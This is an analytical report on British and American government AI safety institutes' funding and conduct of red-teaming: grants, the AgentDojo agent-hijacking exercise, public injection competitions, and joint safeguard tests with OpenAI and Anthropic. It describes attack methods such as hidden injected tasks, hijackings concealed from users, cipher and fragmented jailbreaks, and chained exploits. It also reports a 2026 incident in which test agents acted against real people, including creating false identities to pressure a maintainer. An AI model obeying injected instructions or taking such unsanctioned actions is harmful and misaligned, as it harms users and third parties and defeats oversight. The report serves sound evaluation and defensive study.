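UK AISI has published the titles of all 20 Systemic Safety projects, and none is mainly about attacking models. Two look like defences: a system for keeping data confidential while a model processes it, and a study of how to stop AI from working out where a photograph was taken. Six measure how AI systems behave or what risks they create. The other 12 cover topics such as disinformation during emergencies, judges' use of AI, and training for workers. Some titles could be grouped differently, but none would count as jailbreak research.

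The closest candidate is one of the six measurement projects. Adel Bibi, Philip Torr and Adam Mahdi of the University of Oxford received a grant to evaluate and certify the safety of AI agents that operate a computer. A thorough evaluation of such agents could easily include testing whether they can be hijacked.

The Alignment Project was for research on *misaligned* models, which pursue aims that their developers did not intend. A jailbreak usually involves a user tricking a model that would otherwise behave well. The institute's announcement describes three of the 60 projects, and none of the three is jailbreak research. LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. A group of economists is studying the rules and incentives that govern AI systems, and two Stanford researchers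 are trying to make the results of training more predictable.

Some control research, meaning research on containing misaligned models, involves attacks in which a red team plays a misaligned model and tries to do damage without alerting the monitor. The techniques may resemble jailbreaking, but the estimates below exclude this work because the imagined attacker is the model, not a user.

The Challenge Fund's projects can't be sorted by title because no list of them is available. In its launch announcement, *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund*, the government promised to name the successful projects within 12 weeks. The AI Security Institute announced the winners of the other two schemes on its blog, but its list of organisational posts up to February 2026 includes no such announcement for the Challenge Fund. Researchers may have acknowledged the fund in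 their papers, but those acknowledgements would not give a complete list.

The £5 million fund could pay for 25 awards of £200,000 or 100 awards of £50,000. If the institute divided the money evenly among its four priority areas, safeguards would have received £1.25 million, enough for 6 to 25 awards. Some of those would have gone to defences and measurement. If a third of the safeguards money went to attacks, they would have received about £420,000, enough for two to eight awards.

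The table compares several possibilities with the £36 million the three schemes have offered so far, counting only the first phase of the Systemic Safety Grants.

| What counts as attack research | Amount | Share of £36m |
|---|---|---|
| A third of an even share for safeguards | £0.42m | 1% |
| The whole of an even share for safeguards | £1.25m | 3% |
| The same, plus £200,000 for the Oxford project | £1.45m | 4% |
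| The entire Challenge Fund, plus the Oxford project | £5.2m | 14% |

The last row is unrealistic because it assumes that the institute ignored three of its priorities and funded no defences. An even split is also a guess, and safeguards may have attracted more good proposals than the other areas. But the institute would have had to spend a third of the fund on attacks alone for the share to reach 5%.

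It is also often hard to tell whether a project is an attack or a measurement. UK AISI's own AgentHarm, published in 2025, is a set of harmful tasks for measuring whether AI agents refuse them. The researchers who built it also found that simple universal jailbreaks could be adapted to work on agents. A grant for a similar project would count as measurement by its title, even though it produced a working attack. The true share of grants that fund attacks could therefore be somewhat higher than their titles suggest, even if the institute published them all.

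The American centre does not appear to have offered comparable research grants. The Challenge Fund alone would cost about $6.7 million, two-thirds of the centre's annual budget.

### Other funders and the risk of steering

The best argument for these grants is that they pay for research that would not otherwise happen. The institute made this a condition of the Challenge Fund, and the argument is plausible for some attack research. An AI company has good reason to pay for attacks on its own models, so that it can fix them, but little reason to pay for a public comparison that may show its models to be the weakest. A government has no product to protect, so it can fund such comparisons. It can also fund research on open-weight models, whose developers may be unable to fix copies that people have already downloaded.

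The case for UK grants is weaker for research on defences, because other funders already pay for it. Lin Li and Yarin Gal received $371,000 (£274,000) from Coefficient Giving, an American philanthropic organisation, to make language models harder to manipulate, according to the University of Oxford's *Lin Li and Yarin Gal awarded $371k grant to improve safety*. That is more than the Challenge Fund's maximum grant. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* reports that the AI Safety Fund, which companies and philanthropists support, gave over $5 million to 11 projects, including one on monitors for AI agents.

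The Alan Turing Institute offered money for work on safeguards before UK AISI did. In its *Defence and Security Grand Challenge AI Security Call for Proposals 2024* (2024), it sought outside experts for projects of three to six months on subjects that included the analysis of safeguards.

None of this proves that the Challenge Fund projects would have found money elsewhere. Only about one application in 14 succeeded in the other two schemes, so there were more willing researchers than grants. But a researcher who applies to several funders can truthfully tell each that the work has no other support yet. The institute's condition probably ruled out projects that already had a grant, but it doesn't show that nobody else would have funded the others.

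The opposite worry is that the institute steers the research it pays for. It does in the sense that any funder with a list of priorities does, though the DEF CON workshops suggest that its list was close to what security researchers already wanted to study. A more serious concern is that UK AISI depends on companies to let it test their models. A sponsor in that position might discourage an attack that would embarrass one of them, perhaps without being told to, and the researchers would have little to gain by complaining.

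Companies also have a direct role in the Alignment Project, because each funder may score applications by its own criteria. OpenAI said its contribution would not affect which projects were chosen, according to *OpenAI and Microsoft Back UK Alignment Project*, a summary by the news aggregator Particle.news. The scheme funds little or no jailbreak research, so the companies' role in it matters less here than the institute's dependence on them.

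There is no evidence that the institute has used a grant to suppress a finding. Under the terms of the Systemic Safety Grants, researchers own their results, must make every reasonable effort to share them with the public, and must release any software under an open-source licence. A sponsor is more likely to steer research earlier, while it and the applicant are deciding which models to attack and how. Outsiders would need to see at least the titles of the funded projects to look for a pattern, such as many attacks on open-weight models and hardly any on the products of companies that work with the institute. They can do this for the Systemic Safety Grants, where it hardly matters, but not for the Challenge Fund.

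## Agent hijacking: the joint exercise and the public competitions

Little of the British grant money paid for attacks, but both institutes have worked on agent hijacking in other ways. In January 2025 the American institute published an account of an exercise in which staff from the two countries hijacked an AI agent. UK AISI then helped fund two public competitions in which anyone could attack agents for prize money. The American institute helped judge one and analyse the other.

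### The AgentDojo exercise

US AISI ran the exercise with red-teamers from UK AISI. (The account on NIST's website, in CAISI's *Technical Blog*, uses the name of US AISI's successor because the centre revised the page in December 2025.) The teams used AgentDojo, an open-source test environment from researchers at ETH Zurich that simulates an office suite, a travel service, the messaging program Slack and a bank. The agent's tools are also simulated, so it can send an email or move money without affecting anyone.

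Each test scenario gives the agent a legitimate job and hides a malicious one in the data it has to read. The hijacking succeeds only if the agent completes the malicious job.

The agent ran on the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which earlier AgentDojo results had placed among the models most resistant to hijacking. The American staff spent several days fixing faults in the environment and adding more serious malicious tasks. In one, the agent had to download and run a program from an untrusted address, which could let an attacker take over the user's computer. In others, it had to send all of a user's cloud files to an unknown recipient, or email a personal message containing a link that an attacker could control to everyone the user was due to meet. The staff often got the agent to do each of these, and they released their additions for other researchers.

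The red-teamers developed new attacks on a random selection of the office suite's legitimate jobs, then tested them on jobs they had held back from the same workplace, a precaution UK AISI had also taken in its 2024 tests. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the strongest existing one. The new attacks also worked in the other three workplaces, although the red-teamers had not designed them for those settings.

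The 11% was therefore a poor guide to the model's security. Claude could resist attacks already in circulation, but a criminal has no reason to stick to those. CAISI concluded that testers must keep adapting their attacks to new models. Attacks that can be developed quickly are more worrying, but CAISI did not report how long the red-teamers took, so the 81% is hard to compare with UK AISI's jailbreak times.

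### One attempt or twenty-five

A model's output varies from one run to the next, so an attack that fails once may succeed the next time. To measure the effect of repetition, the American staff took five malicious jobs:

- sending a harmless email to an untrusted recipient;
- downloading and running a malicious program;
- sending a two-factor authentication code to an untrusted recipient;
- sending a personalised phishing email to everyone the user was meeting that day; and
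- emailing out the user's five largest files, deleting the originals and sending the user a ransom demand.

With one attempt each, the attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average. When the staff tried each attack 25 times, the average rose to 80%.

This is a much smaller rise than one might expect. If an attack has a probability *p* of succeeding and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

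1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

For a probability of 57% and 25 attempts, that is 1 − 0.43^25, which falls short of 100% by less than one part in a billion. If every attack had had the same 57% chance, practically all of them would have succeeded by the 25th attempt. The measured 80% means that the agent resisted some attacks again and again. The invented rates in this table produce both of the real averages:

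| Malicious job | Success with one attempt | At least one success in 25 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | practically 100% |
| B | 90% | practically 100% |
| C | 70% | practically 100% |
| D | 30% | 99.99% |
| E | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 57% | 80% |

Each malicious job can appear alongside many legitimate ones, so the agent may actually have resisted a fifth of the combinations for every job instead of resisting one job in every combination. Repeated resistance also doesn't prove that an attack can never work. An attack with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 78% chance of failing 25 times in a row and a 37% chance of failing 100 times in a row.

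How much this matters depends on how easily the attacker can try again. Someone who hijacks agents by email can send 25 messages almost as easily as one, but an attacker who has to slip a malicious comment into a company's code may get only one chance, because whoever notices it will delete it and look for others.

The average also gives a stray email the same weight as a ransom demand. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a stray email costs the user £1 and a ransom attack costs £10,000. Attackers succeed against one agent in 90% of attempts to send the email and 10% of attempts at ransom. For a second agent, the rates are reversed. Both agents have an average attack success rate of 50%, but one attempt at each job costs the first agent's user about £1,000 on average and the second agent's user about £9,000. If the attacker can make 25 independent attempts at ransom, the first agent's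 risk rises from 10% to 93%, which makes it hardly safer than the second.

In the real exercise, the malicious program was highly damaging, and it was easy to get the agent to run it. The theft of files for ransom succeeded much less often, though CAISI warned against neglecting it. Some of those failures may have had little to do with resistance, since the task has many steps and a 2024 agent may have tried to obey but got one wrong. If so, a more capable agent would be easier to use for ransom even if it were no more willing to obey strangers.

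### The 2025 competition

Gray Swan, a security company founded by computer scientists from Carnegie Mellon University, hosted the first competition from 8 March to 6 April 2025. UK AISI, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind sponsored $171,800 in prizes, according to the rules in Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge*. Participants had to write their attacks without automated tools and did not know which models they were attacking. Half the money went to the people with the most successful attacks. Smaller prizes went to newcomers and to the first person to defeat a model on all of a week's tasks. Another $10,000 went to people who found harmless requests that the models refused, which matters because a model could resist every attack by refusing everything.

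*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025), the paper on the results, describes 44 tasks set in simulated deployments. In one, a medical clerk agent had to keep patients' records from other patients, and in another, a shopping agent had to refuse to buy a gun for a 14-year-old. Almost 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts against 22 models. About 62,000 attempts succeeded, and every model failed at every task at least once.

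The best attackers may have run out of combinations of model and task to defeat. Gray Swan (2025) reported that the top five participants each defeated exactly 924, out of at most 968 (22 × 44). A five-way tie would be a strange coincidence unless 924 was the most that anyone could reach.

The competition included both hijacking and jailbreaking. In some tasks participants talked to the agent directly, and in others they wrote text that the agent would read in a document or a log. Zou and colleagues report average success rates of 27.1% for instructions hidden in such text and 5.7% for direct attacks. Both averages are higher than the overall rate of 3.4% (62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts), so they must have been calculated differently. The gap between the two kinds of attack is probably real, but neither rate is very informative by itself.

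*Our 2025 year in review*, by UK AISI's director (Beaumont, 2025), counts the 62,000 successes as "vulnerabilities". This is misleading. If the successes were spread evenly, there would be about 64 for each combination of model and task. Some of the 64 will have used different methods, but repeated successes with the same method reveal only one vulnerability.

Some attacks were wrongly counted as successes. Programs and language models did most of the judging, and participants learned to fool these judges as well as the agents. One task was to make an agent speak French, which its instructions forbade. A participant passed by getting it to repeat a single French word that looks English.

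Zou and colleagues used a stricter automated judge to select 4,700 attacks for the Agent Red Teaming benchmark and tested 19 models on it. With one attempt per task, attacks succeeded on between 20% and 60% of the tasks, depending on the model. With ten attempts, they succeeded on nearly all the tasks for most models. In the AgentDojo exercise, the success rate reached only 80% after 25 attempts. The models and tasks were different, but the gap is probably also due to the American staff repeating the same attacks. The benchmark has about 107 attacks for each task, so an attacker can try different wording when one attack fails.

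### Hijackings that the user does not notice

The second competition dealt only with hijacking. Anthropic proposed it, and Gray Swan again hosted. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, March 2026) reported the results.

The organisers added a new requirement that most attacks achieve the harmful action without leaving any sign of it in the agent's final reply. They did this because a user who asks an agent for a summary usually reads only the summary, not the long record of what the agent did to produce it. In one scenario, a user asks for any urgent emails, and the attacker tries to make the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. If this works, the user gets an ordinary summary and misses the deadline.

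The 41 scenarios covered agents that use tools such as email, agents that write code, and agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. A program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model scored the final reply. In seven scenarios, only the action counted. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Of these attempts, 8,648 succeeded, including at least one against every model.

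Claude Opus 4.5 was the most robust model, with attacks succeeding in 0.5% of attempts, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the least robust, at 8.5%. But participants found at least one successful attack on Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the final results, and on Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. Successes accumulated at a fairly steady rate for every model, so participants would probably have found more in a longer competition.

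The 0.5% rate includes all the failed experiments that came before each success. Like UK AISI's jailbreak times, it therefore reflects how hard an attack is to discover, not how well it works when reused. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the models they had come from, the attacks worked at least half the time, even on the Claude and GPT models. That is a better reason for concern than the one given in a blog post. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) argued that such a rate is dangerous because agents may process thousands of outside inputs a day, but almost none of those inputs are attacks.

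More capable models were not reliably safer. Scores on the science test GPQA correlated only weakly with attack success, and the correlation was not statistically significant (*r* = −0.31, *p* = 0.3). UK AISI had also found little connection in its own comparison. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on the test, but attackers succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Within the Claude family, the more capable models resisted attacks better, which suggests that a company's training methods matter more than a model's general ability.

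The attackers could see the whole conversation before writing their text and knew which action they had to cause, advantages that a criminal would lack. The organisers also asked companies to switch off any filters, so the results apply to model-level safeguards. For these reasons, Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are to a single-turn attack.

Later evidence casts doubt on that. OpenAI trained a model, GPT-Red, to hijack other models and tested it against GPT-5.1 on a copy of the competition. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026). Human red-teamers succeeded in 13%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI*. These are OpenAI's own figures, and GPT-Red may have had many more attempts than the humans. But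 the results suggest that a competition that bans automation can miss most of the scenarios in which a model is vulnerable.

OpenAI also trains its models on GPT-Red's attacks, and the newer GPT-5.6 Sol resists them far better, though The Decoder noted that about 3.8% of the stronger injections still succeeded. Google also went from last place to first, though on a different test. Gray Swan's later Frontier Hazard Tracker found that attackers hijacked Google's Gemini 4 Argon in 2.3% of cases within 15 attacks, the lowest rate of any model, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL had the highest rate, at 94.3%.

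### Attacks that transfer

An attack that works on one company's model may also work on another's. To test this, Dziemian and colleagues ran 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. The 44 attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. These rates are close to the highest one could expect, since an attack often fails when repeated on its original target.

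Attacks that worked on vulnerable models hardly ever worked on robust ones. None of the attacks that succeeded against Alibaba's Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5, and 1% worked on the less robust Claude Sonnet 4.5, but they succeeded 25% to 64% of the time on other vulnerable models. Zou and colleagues had found the same asymmetry in 2025.

Dziemian and colleagues suggest that an attack which overcomes strong safety training must exploit something basic in how language models follow instructions, whereas simpler tricks work on weak models. The asymmetry would also appear if models differed only in how hard they are to hijack, since an attack that works on a robust model would usually work on a weaker one. The two explanations are compatible, and the data cannot easily separate them. Forty-four attacks is a small sample, and participants could adapt an attack from one model to another during the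 competition, which would make transfer look more common than it is.

A few participants produced many of the findings. One person wrote all 63 versions of a template that worked, with minor changes, in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. If that person had not entered, several models might have looked more secure.

Because of this asymmetry, attacks on the strongest models are the most useful to defenders and the most dangerous to publish. Developers can study them to learn about weaknesses their own models probably share, but a criminal who obtained them could probably hijack agents from every company.

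### Money, judging and data

The institutes contributed different things to the two competitions and got different things back.

| | 2025 competition | Competition reported in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Prize money | $171,800 | $40,000 |
| UK AISI's contribution | Money, help with setting up the automated judges, and rulings on appeals | Money, and advice on scenarios and scoring |
| The American institute's contribution | Judging, from 2 April | Advice on scenarios and scoring, and methods of analysis |
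| Attack data for the institutes | UK AISI co-wrote the paper; no published terms | Everything, for both |
| Attack data for the companies | Everything, for the co-sponsors | Attacks on their own models and on open-weight models |
| Released or planned for the public | Test cases | The test environment and 95 attacks on Qwen3 VL |
| Kept closed | The benchmark's leaderboard and seven models' names | Nearly all the attacks |

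The competitions were cheap. The 2025 prize pool was worth about £129,000, less than the largest grant available from the Challenge Fund, and UK AISI paid only part of it. The pool works out to $2.77 per successful attack, excluding Gray Swan's costs and the time of the many participants who won nothing. UK AISI also used the competition for recruitment, joining Gray Swan in offering the ten best participants fast-tracked job interviews.

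UK AISI's judging probably mattered more than its money. Participants could appeal if the automated judges rejected an attack. A stronger model reviewed the appeal first, and the institute's staff decided the cases it also rejected. A company ruling on attacks against its own model would have had a conflict of interest. US AISI had a smaller role, as Gray Swan (2025) announced it as a co-judge only on 2 April, four days before the competition ended.

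In 2026 the American centre, by then called CAISI, helped with the analysis. It wrote in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that it would use the data to improve its own security tests, which had already included hijacking tests of Chinese models. CAISI does not appear to have sponsored the prizes, so a government institute could evidently get the full data without paying for it.

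The most important difference between the competitions is who gets the data. In 2025, each co-sponsoring company received every attack, including those on its rivals' models. Under the later terms, companies receive only the attacks on their own models and on open-weight models, and Gray Swan withholds the rest. This keeps the test useful, because a company that trained its model on all the attacks would score well whether or not the model could resist new ones. The later terms also make the two institutes the only bodies outside Gray Swan with the complete set, which is reasonable because they have no rival model to sell.

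Outsiders can do much less. They can run their own attacks in the published test environment, or ask Gray Swan to run the full benchmark on a model for them, but they cannot check whether the judges were right to count a given attack as a success. An independent check would be valuable because Gray Swan sells security products to Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, whose staff were among the paper's co-authors. There is no particular sign of bias, since the participants did not know which model was which, and a program checked the harmful action in nearly every scenario. Gray Swan also named all 13 models this time, whereas in 2025 it withheld seven names at the companies' request.

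The published attacks on Qwen3 VL failed on every closed model tested. Dziemian described them as safe to publish because they would not compromise proprietary systems. Publishing on that basis protects the participating companies better than it protects people who run their own copies of Qwen.

In October 2026, Gray Swan announced a $300,000 challenge, its largest yet. Gray Swan's *Latest News* credits the prize pool to the company and leading AI labs, with no mention of either institute.

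## Government red-teaming inside OpenAI and Anthropic

The competitions tested models from the outside, and participants in the first one did not know which models they were attacking. Staff from the two institutes have also attacked safeguards that OpenAI and Anthropic were still building, after the companies explained how those safeguards worked. The companies fixed serious weaknesses as a result, but most of what the public knows about this work comes from the companies themselves.

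### The first agreements and joint tests

UK AISI was testing unreleased models by February 2024, according to its *Updates on AISI's work*. In April, the British and American institutes agreed to test models jointly and share access to them, according to UK AISI's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership*. US AISI reached agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI on 29 August. Each company promised access to its major new models before and after release, and US AISI planned to work with UK AISI to suggest safety improvements, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) notes that the agreements were not legally binding.

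The institutes ran their first joint test on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which their red-teamers also hijacked in the AgentDojo exercise. The test covered the model's knowledge of biology, its hacking and programming abilities, and its safeguards. Each institute ran its own tests, and both gave Anthropic their findings before the company released the model on 22 October 2024.

NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* mentions "a limited period" of access but not its length. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published the week the model was released, reports that the institute allowed a few days for automated tests, one to two weeks for tests with new attack strategies and some expert red-teaming, and several weeks for the most thorough red-teaming. The safeguard tests on Sonnet mostly reused existing attacks with few or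 no changes, so they were probably among the quicker ones.

In their full report, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) describe those tests in detail. UK AISI used questions from HarmBench and a private set about crime, on which the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, had advised. Its main attack followed a publicly known method, which it had tuned to the June 2024 version of Sonnet. It also tried two other public attacks. The figures show how often each version complied:

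| Attack and questions | June version | October version |
|---|---|---|
| Main attack, HarmBench, first answer | 98.7% | 77.8% |
| Main attack, private crime questions, first answer | 97.1% | 71.8% |
| Second attack, HarmBench, first answer | 25.0% | 35.7% |
| Third attack, other harmful requests, best of 20 answers | 53% | 19% |

The October version did better in three of the four rows, but this is weak evidence of stronger safeguards because UK AISI had not adapted its main attack to the new version, and an attack usually works best on the model it was tuned to. With five attempts per question, the unchanged attack still got compliant answers to 97.8% of the HarmBench questions. When the model acted as an agent, a simple template raised its compliance with harmful tasks from 12.9% to 84.4%.

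US AISI graded the model's answers to harmful requests on a helpfulness scale of 1 to 5. Without an attack, 98% of the answers scored 1. Under each of four attacks, one of which UK AISI had developed, at least half scored 4 or 5.

UK AISI concluded that the safeguards would not reliably stop a determined person from getting answers to malicious questions. Both institutes said that other companies' models had similar weaknesses and that the test results did not show whether Sonnet was fit for release. Anthropic had little reason to hold the model back on this evidence, since the June version was already on sale and was even more vulnerable to the main attack. The public learned of the results on 19 November, four weeks after the release.

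The second joint test was of OpenAI's o1, and it left out safeguards altogether. In their report on that model, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) explain that the version they received lacked some of the protections planned for the public one. They do not give this as the reason for the omission, but it probably was, because a jailbreak might have worked only on a version that no customer could use. Experts from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency helped US AISI with the hacking tests, according to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. o1 solved 45% of 40 public hacking challenges, compared with 35% for the best of the earlier models. (The summary and the full report disagree on one of UK AISI's own hacking results, which is 36% in the summary and 46% in the report.)

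The institutes published their o1 results on 18 December 2024, 13 days after the model's release. OpenAI mentioned the tests in o1's system card but left out the findings. UK AISI withheld its biology results for both models. It has said that it cannot publish everything because its results often contain sensitive material.

### From single tests to continuing work

Testing a model just before release leaves little time for repairs. If red-teamers find a jailbreak a week before launch, the company can block it, but the testers may never learn whether a slight variation still works. During 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic let the institutes test their safeguards repeatedly, and each company published an account of the work on 12 September.

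*Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (Anthropic, 2025) describes consultations that grew into an ongoing partnership. Both institutes tested successive versions of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which are meant to detect and block jailbreaks. They attacked the classifiers on Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 before Anthropic released those models, and kept finding weaknesses after release. At critical times, Anthropic and the testers were in contact daily.

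According to *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (OpenAI, 2025), UK AISI began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025. The institute attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and the institute attacked it again. The teams met about once a week while OpenAI prepared and released ChatGPT Agent, which can use websites on a person's behalf, and then GPT-5.

The cycle does not always finish before a release, as OpenAI's unverified repairs to GPT-5.5 showed in 2026.

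### What the companies supplied

Both companies gave the testers far more than a customer gets. The table shows what OpenAI gave UK AISI for the work on biological misuse and what Anthropic gave government testers in general.

| Kind of access | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Unfinished safeguards | Prototypes | Prototypes |
| Models with fewer protections | Helpful-only versions | Helpful-only versions, and a range from no protection to full protection |
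| Internal documents | Policy on biological misuse | Design of the safeguards, known weaknesses, prohibited requests and grading criteria |
| Signals from the safeguards | Written reasoning of the monitoring models | Classifier scores |
| Enforcement | Account bans and some other measures switched off | No mention of account bans |

Prototypes mainly speed up repairs. A company can change the basic design of a safeguard fairly cheaply before its products depend on it.

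Helpful-only models let testers work on one safeguard at a time. Suppose, for illustration, that a model's trained refusals stop 99 of every 100 attack prompts and a classifier stops 99 of every 100 that remain. An outsider has to get past both at once, which takes 10,000 attempts on average. A tester with a helpful-only model can expect to get past the classifier alone in about 100 attempts, then get past the refusals in about 100 more. The two attacks may not work when combined, but the tester has avoided most of the search. Testers also grade jailbroken answers against the helpful-only model's answers.

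Testers can see from the company's internal policies which questions its model should refuse to answer. A policy on biology might allow questions about how a virus spreads but forbid questions about making it more infectious. Without the policy, a tester could spend a week on an "attack" that only produced answers the company allows.

Testers can see from classifier scores how close a failed attempt came to working, whereas an outsider may learn only that something blocked the prompt. The scores help testers much as clicks help a thief open a combination lock. A lock with three wheels of ten digits has 1,000 combinations, but if each wheel clicks at the right digit, the thief needs at most 30 tries. The written reasoning of OpenAI's monitoring models can also help, because it indicates why they flagged a conversation or let it pass.

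Suspending account bans saves the testers from having to start again with new accounts. If OpenAI banned an account after ten flagged messages, and a jailbreak took 500 flagged messages to develop, an outsider would need 50 accounts.

The testers' successes therefore overstate what an ordinary attacker can do. OpenAI also notes that real attackers would lack the testers' non-public tools and information and would face bans. By the end of the most intensive testing, a universal jailbreak against OpenAI's full set of safeguards required sophisticated techniques and triggered many warnings during development. OpenAI expects its monitoring would detect a real attacker doing this and eventually lead to a ban. The example safety case by Clymer and colleagues would express such obstacles as extra hours of work for an attacker, but neither company's account includes such an estimate.

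However, someone who receives a finished jailbreak from its inventor does not trigger the warnings that were triggered while it was being developed. A simple check would be to try each finished jailbreak from a new, ordinary account on the public version of the product, but neither company reports having done so.

A short test can also understate the danger. A small team of testers has a few weeks, while the public can attack a model for as long as the company offers it. US AISI and UK AISI warned in 2024 that users would probably find more thorough ways around Sonnet's safeguards than they had. By December 2025, UK AISI had found a universal jailbreak for every system its red team had tested. If testers with all these advantages had tried for weeks and failed, that would have been strong evidence that a system was secure.

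### What the testers found

Government red-teamers found several kinds of weakness in Anthropic's classifiers. Some attacks planted misleading text to influence a classifier's judgement, while others disguised harmful requests with ciphers or broke harmful text into harmless-looking pieces. The testers also built software that refined a weak jailbreak until it became an effective universal one. Anthropic patched the vulnerability to planted text and improved its filters against disguised and broken-up text. In September 2025 it was still using the automated attack's results to strengthen its safeguards.

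One universal jailbreak led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards. The jailbreak encoded harmful exchanges in a way that Anthropic's usual detection methods missed. Anthropic could have blocked it alone, but others based on the same weakness might still have worked, so the new design was meant to deal with the whole class. CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* attributes the decision to the severity of the flaw, but Anthropic cites the number of attacks that the same weakness could allow. Such a redesign is much more useful than a patch if it works, but Anthropic's account gives no test results. Anthropic also has not said which institute found the jailbreak.

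UK AISI's work with OpenAI produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Depending on the problem, OpenAI changed its products, corrected its policy enforcement or trained its classifiers further. Some flaws were in the product's configuration, which let harmful material enter or leave without triggering moderation. Tests of the model alone would have missed these, because a model and its classifier can both work as intended while the product fails to send the classifier everything it needs to check.

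OpenAI also used UK AISI's universal jailbreaks to measure and improve its monitoring. According to OpenAI, the institute considered the full set of safeguards substantially stronger by the end. This is plausible, but OpenAI gives no attack success rates from before and after the changes. OpenAI had also run three testing campaigns of its own, with more than 5,000 hours of work, so it is hard to tell how much UK AISI contributed to the improvement.

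CAISI's work with OpenAI focused on agent hijacking. Its team had early access to ChatGPT Agent and later found two new conventional software vulnerabilities in the released product. These seemed useless at first because of other protections. (OpenAI attributes this mistake to CAISI, while CyberScoop attributed it to OpenAI's engineers.) The team then combined the vulnerabilities with agent hijacking in an attack that worked about half the time. Under certain conditions, an attacker could have remotely controlled the computer systems that the agent could reach during a session and impersonated the user on websites where the user had logged in.

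OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. The fix was probably quick partly because the attack chained several flaws together, so removing any one of them would stop it, and because a software bug usually has a definite repair. Hijacking by itself is much harder to eliminate, as the public competitions showed. The finding also depended on a team with expertise in both jailbreaks and conventional security. A jailbreak specialist might never have looked for the software flaws, and a conventional security tester might have dismissed them as harmless. CAISI also used ChatGPT Agent to help find the agent's own vulnerabilities.

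### The agreements of 2026

On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements giving it similar access to models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers often give the centre models with reduced safeguards or none. Staff from other parts of the government may take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified environments. Testers there can use secret knowledge about weapons, but they are less likely to publish what they find. The centre's total of more than 40 evaluations includes tests of models' abilities, so it is not a count of jailbreak attempts.

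Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* names OpenAI and Anthropic as the companies that renegotiated their 2024 agreements. NIST's announcement says only that the new terms reflect instructions from the commerce secretary and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. Tom's Hardware also wrote that every major American AI developer now took part, but its list of five companies did not include Meta.

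CAISI's testing remains voluntary, but companies may have strong reasons to agree to it. Refusing would be a considerable risk for a company in Anthropic's position. When Anthropic's new terms became public, it had two unresolved lawsuits over its dispute with the government. The Pentagon had declared the company a supply chain risk in March, after Anthropic refused to loosen its restrictions on autonomous weapons. The day before the announcement, the press reported that the administration was considering compulsory reviews of new models.

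Microsoft announced agreements with CAISI and UK AISI on the same day. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* says the company will work with CAISI on data sets and methods for testing how models fail or can be misused. With UK AISI, Microsoft planned to study dangerous abilities and the safeguards against them. UK AISI's *Partnering with Microsoft to strengthen frontier AI safety* describes the same plans. Neither announcement says whether Microsoft will supply prototypes or suspend account bans, so testers may get less access than OpenAI and Anthropic gave them in 2025.

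UK AISI also signed a research agreement with Google DeepMind in December 2025. By July 2026, the institute was red-teaming the monitors that leading AI companies use internally.

Testing models without their usual safeguards can endanger people outside the test. In July 2026 UK AISI gave seven models a hacking exercise on simulated networks, with access to the open internet and the developers' cyber classifiers switched off. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these, in about a fifth of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and created false identities to pressure the person who had to approve it, who refused. The behaviour began on 25 July. The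 institute's security staff detected unusual data transfers on 28 July and stopped every run within an hour of the alert, and the institute has found no evidence of real-world harm. The agents had no instructions to deceive anyone, but they also had none to leave real people alone, and an error in some runs made the intended solution look impossible. UK AISI responded with tighter controls on internet access and plans for live monitoring, and Anthropic said it would examine the transcripts. The incident was not a jailbreak, since nobody was trying to get past a refusal. But the institute had asked for models without their classifiers and then failed to watch them closely enough, which gives companies a reasonable argument for stricter conditions on access.

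### Independence

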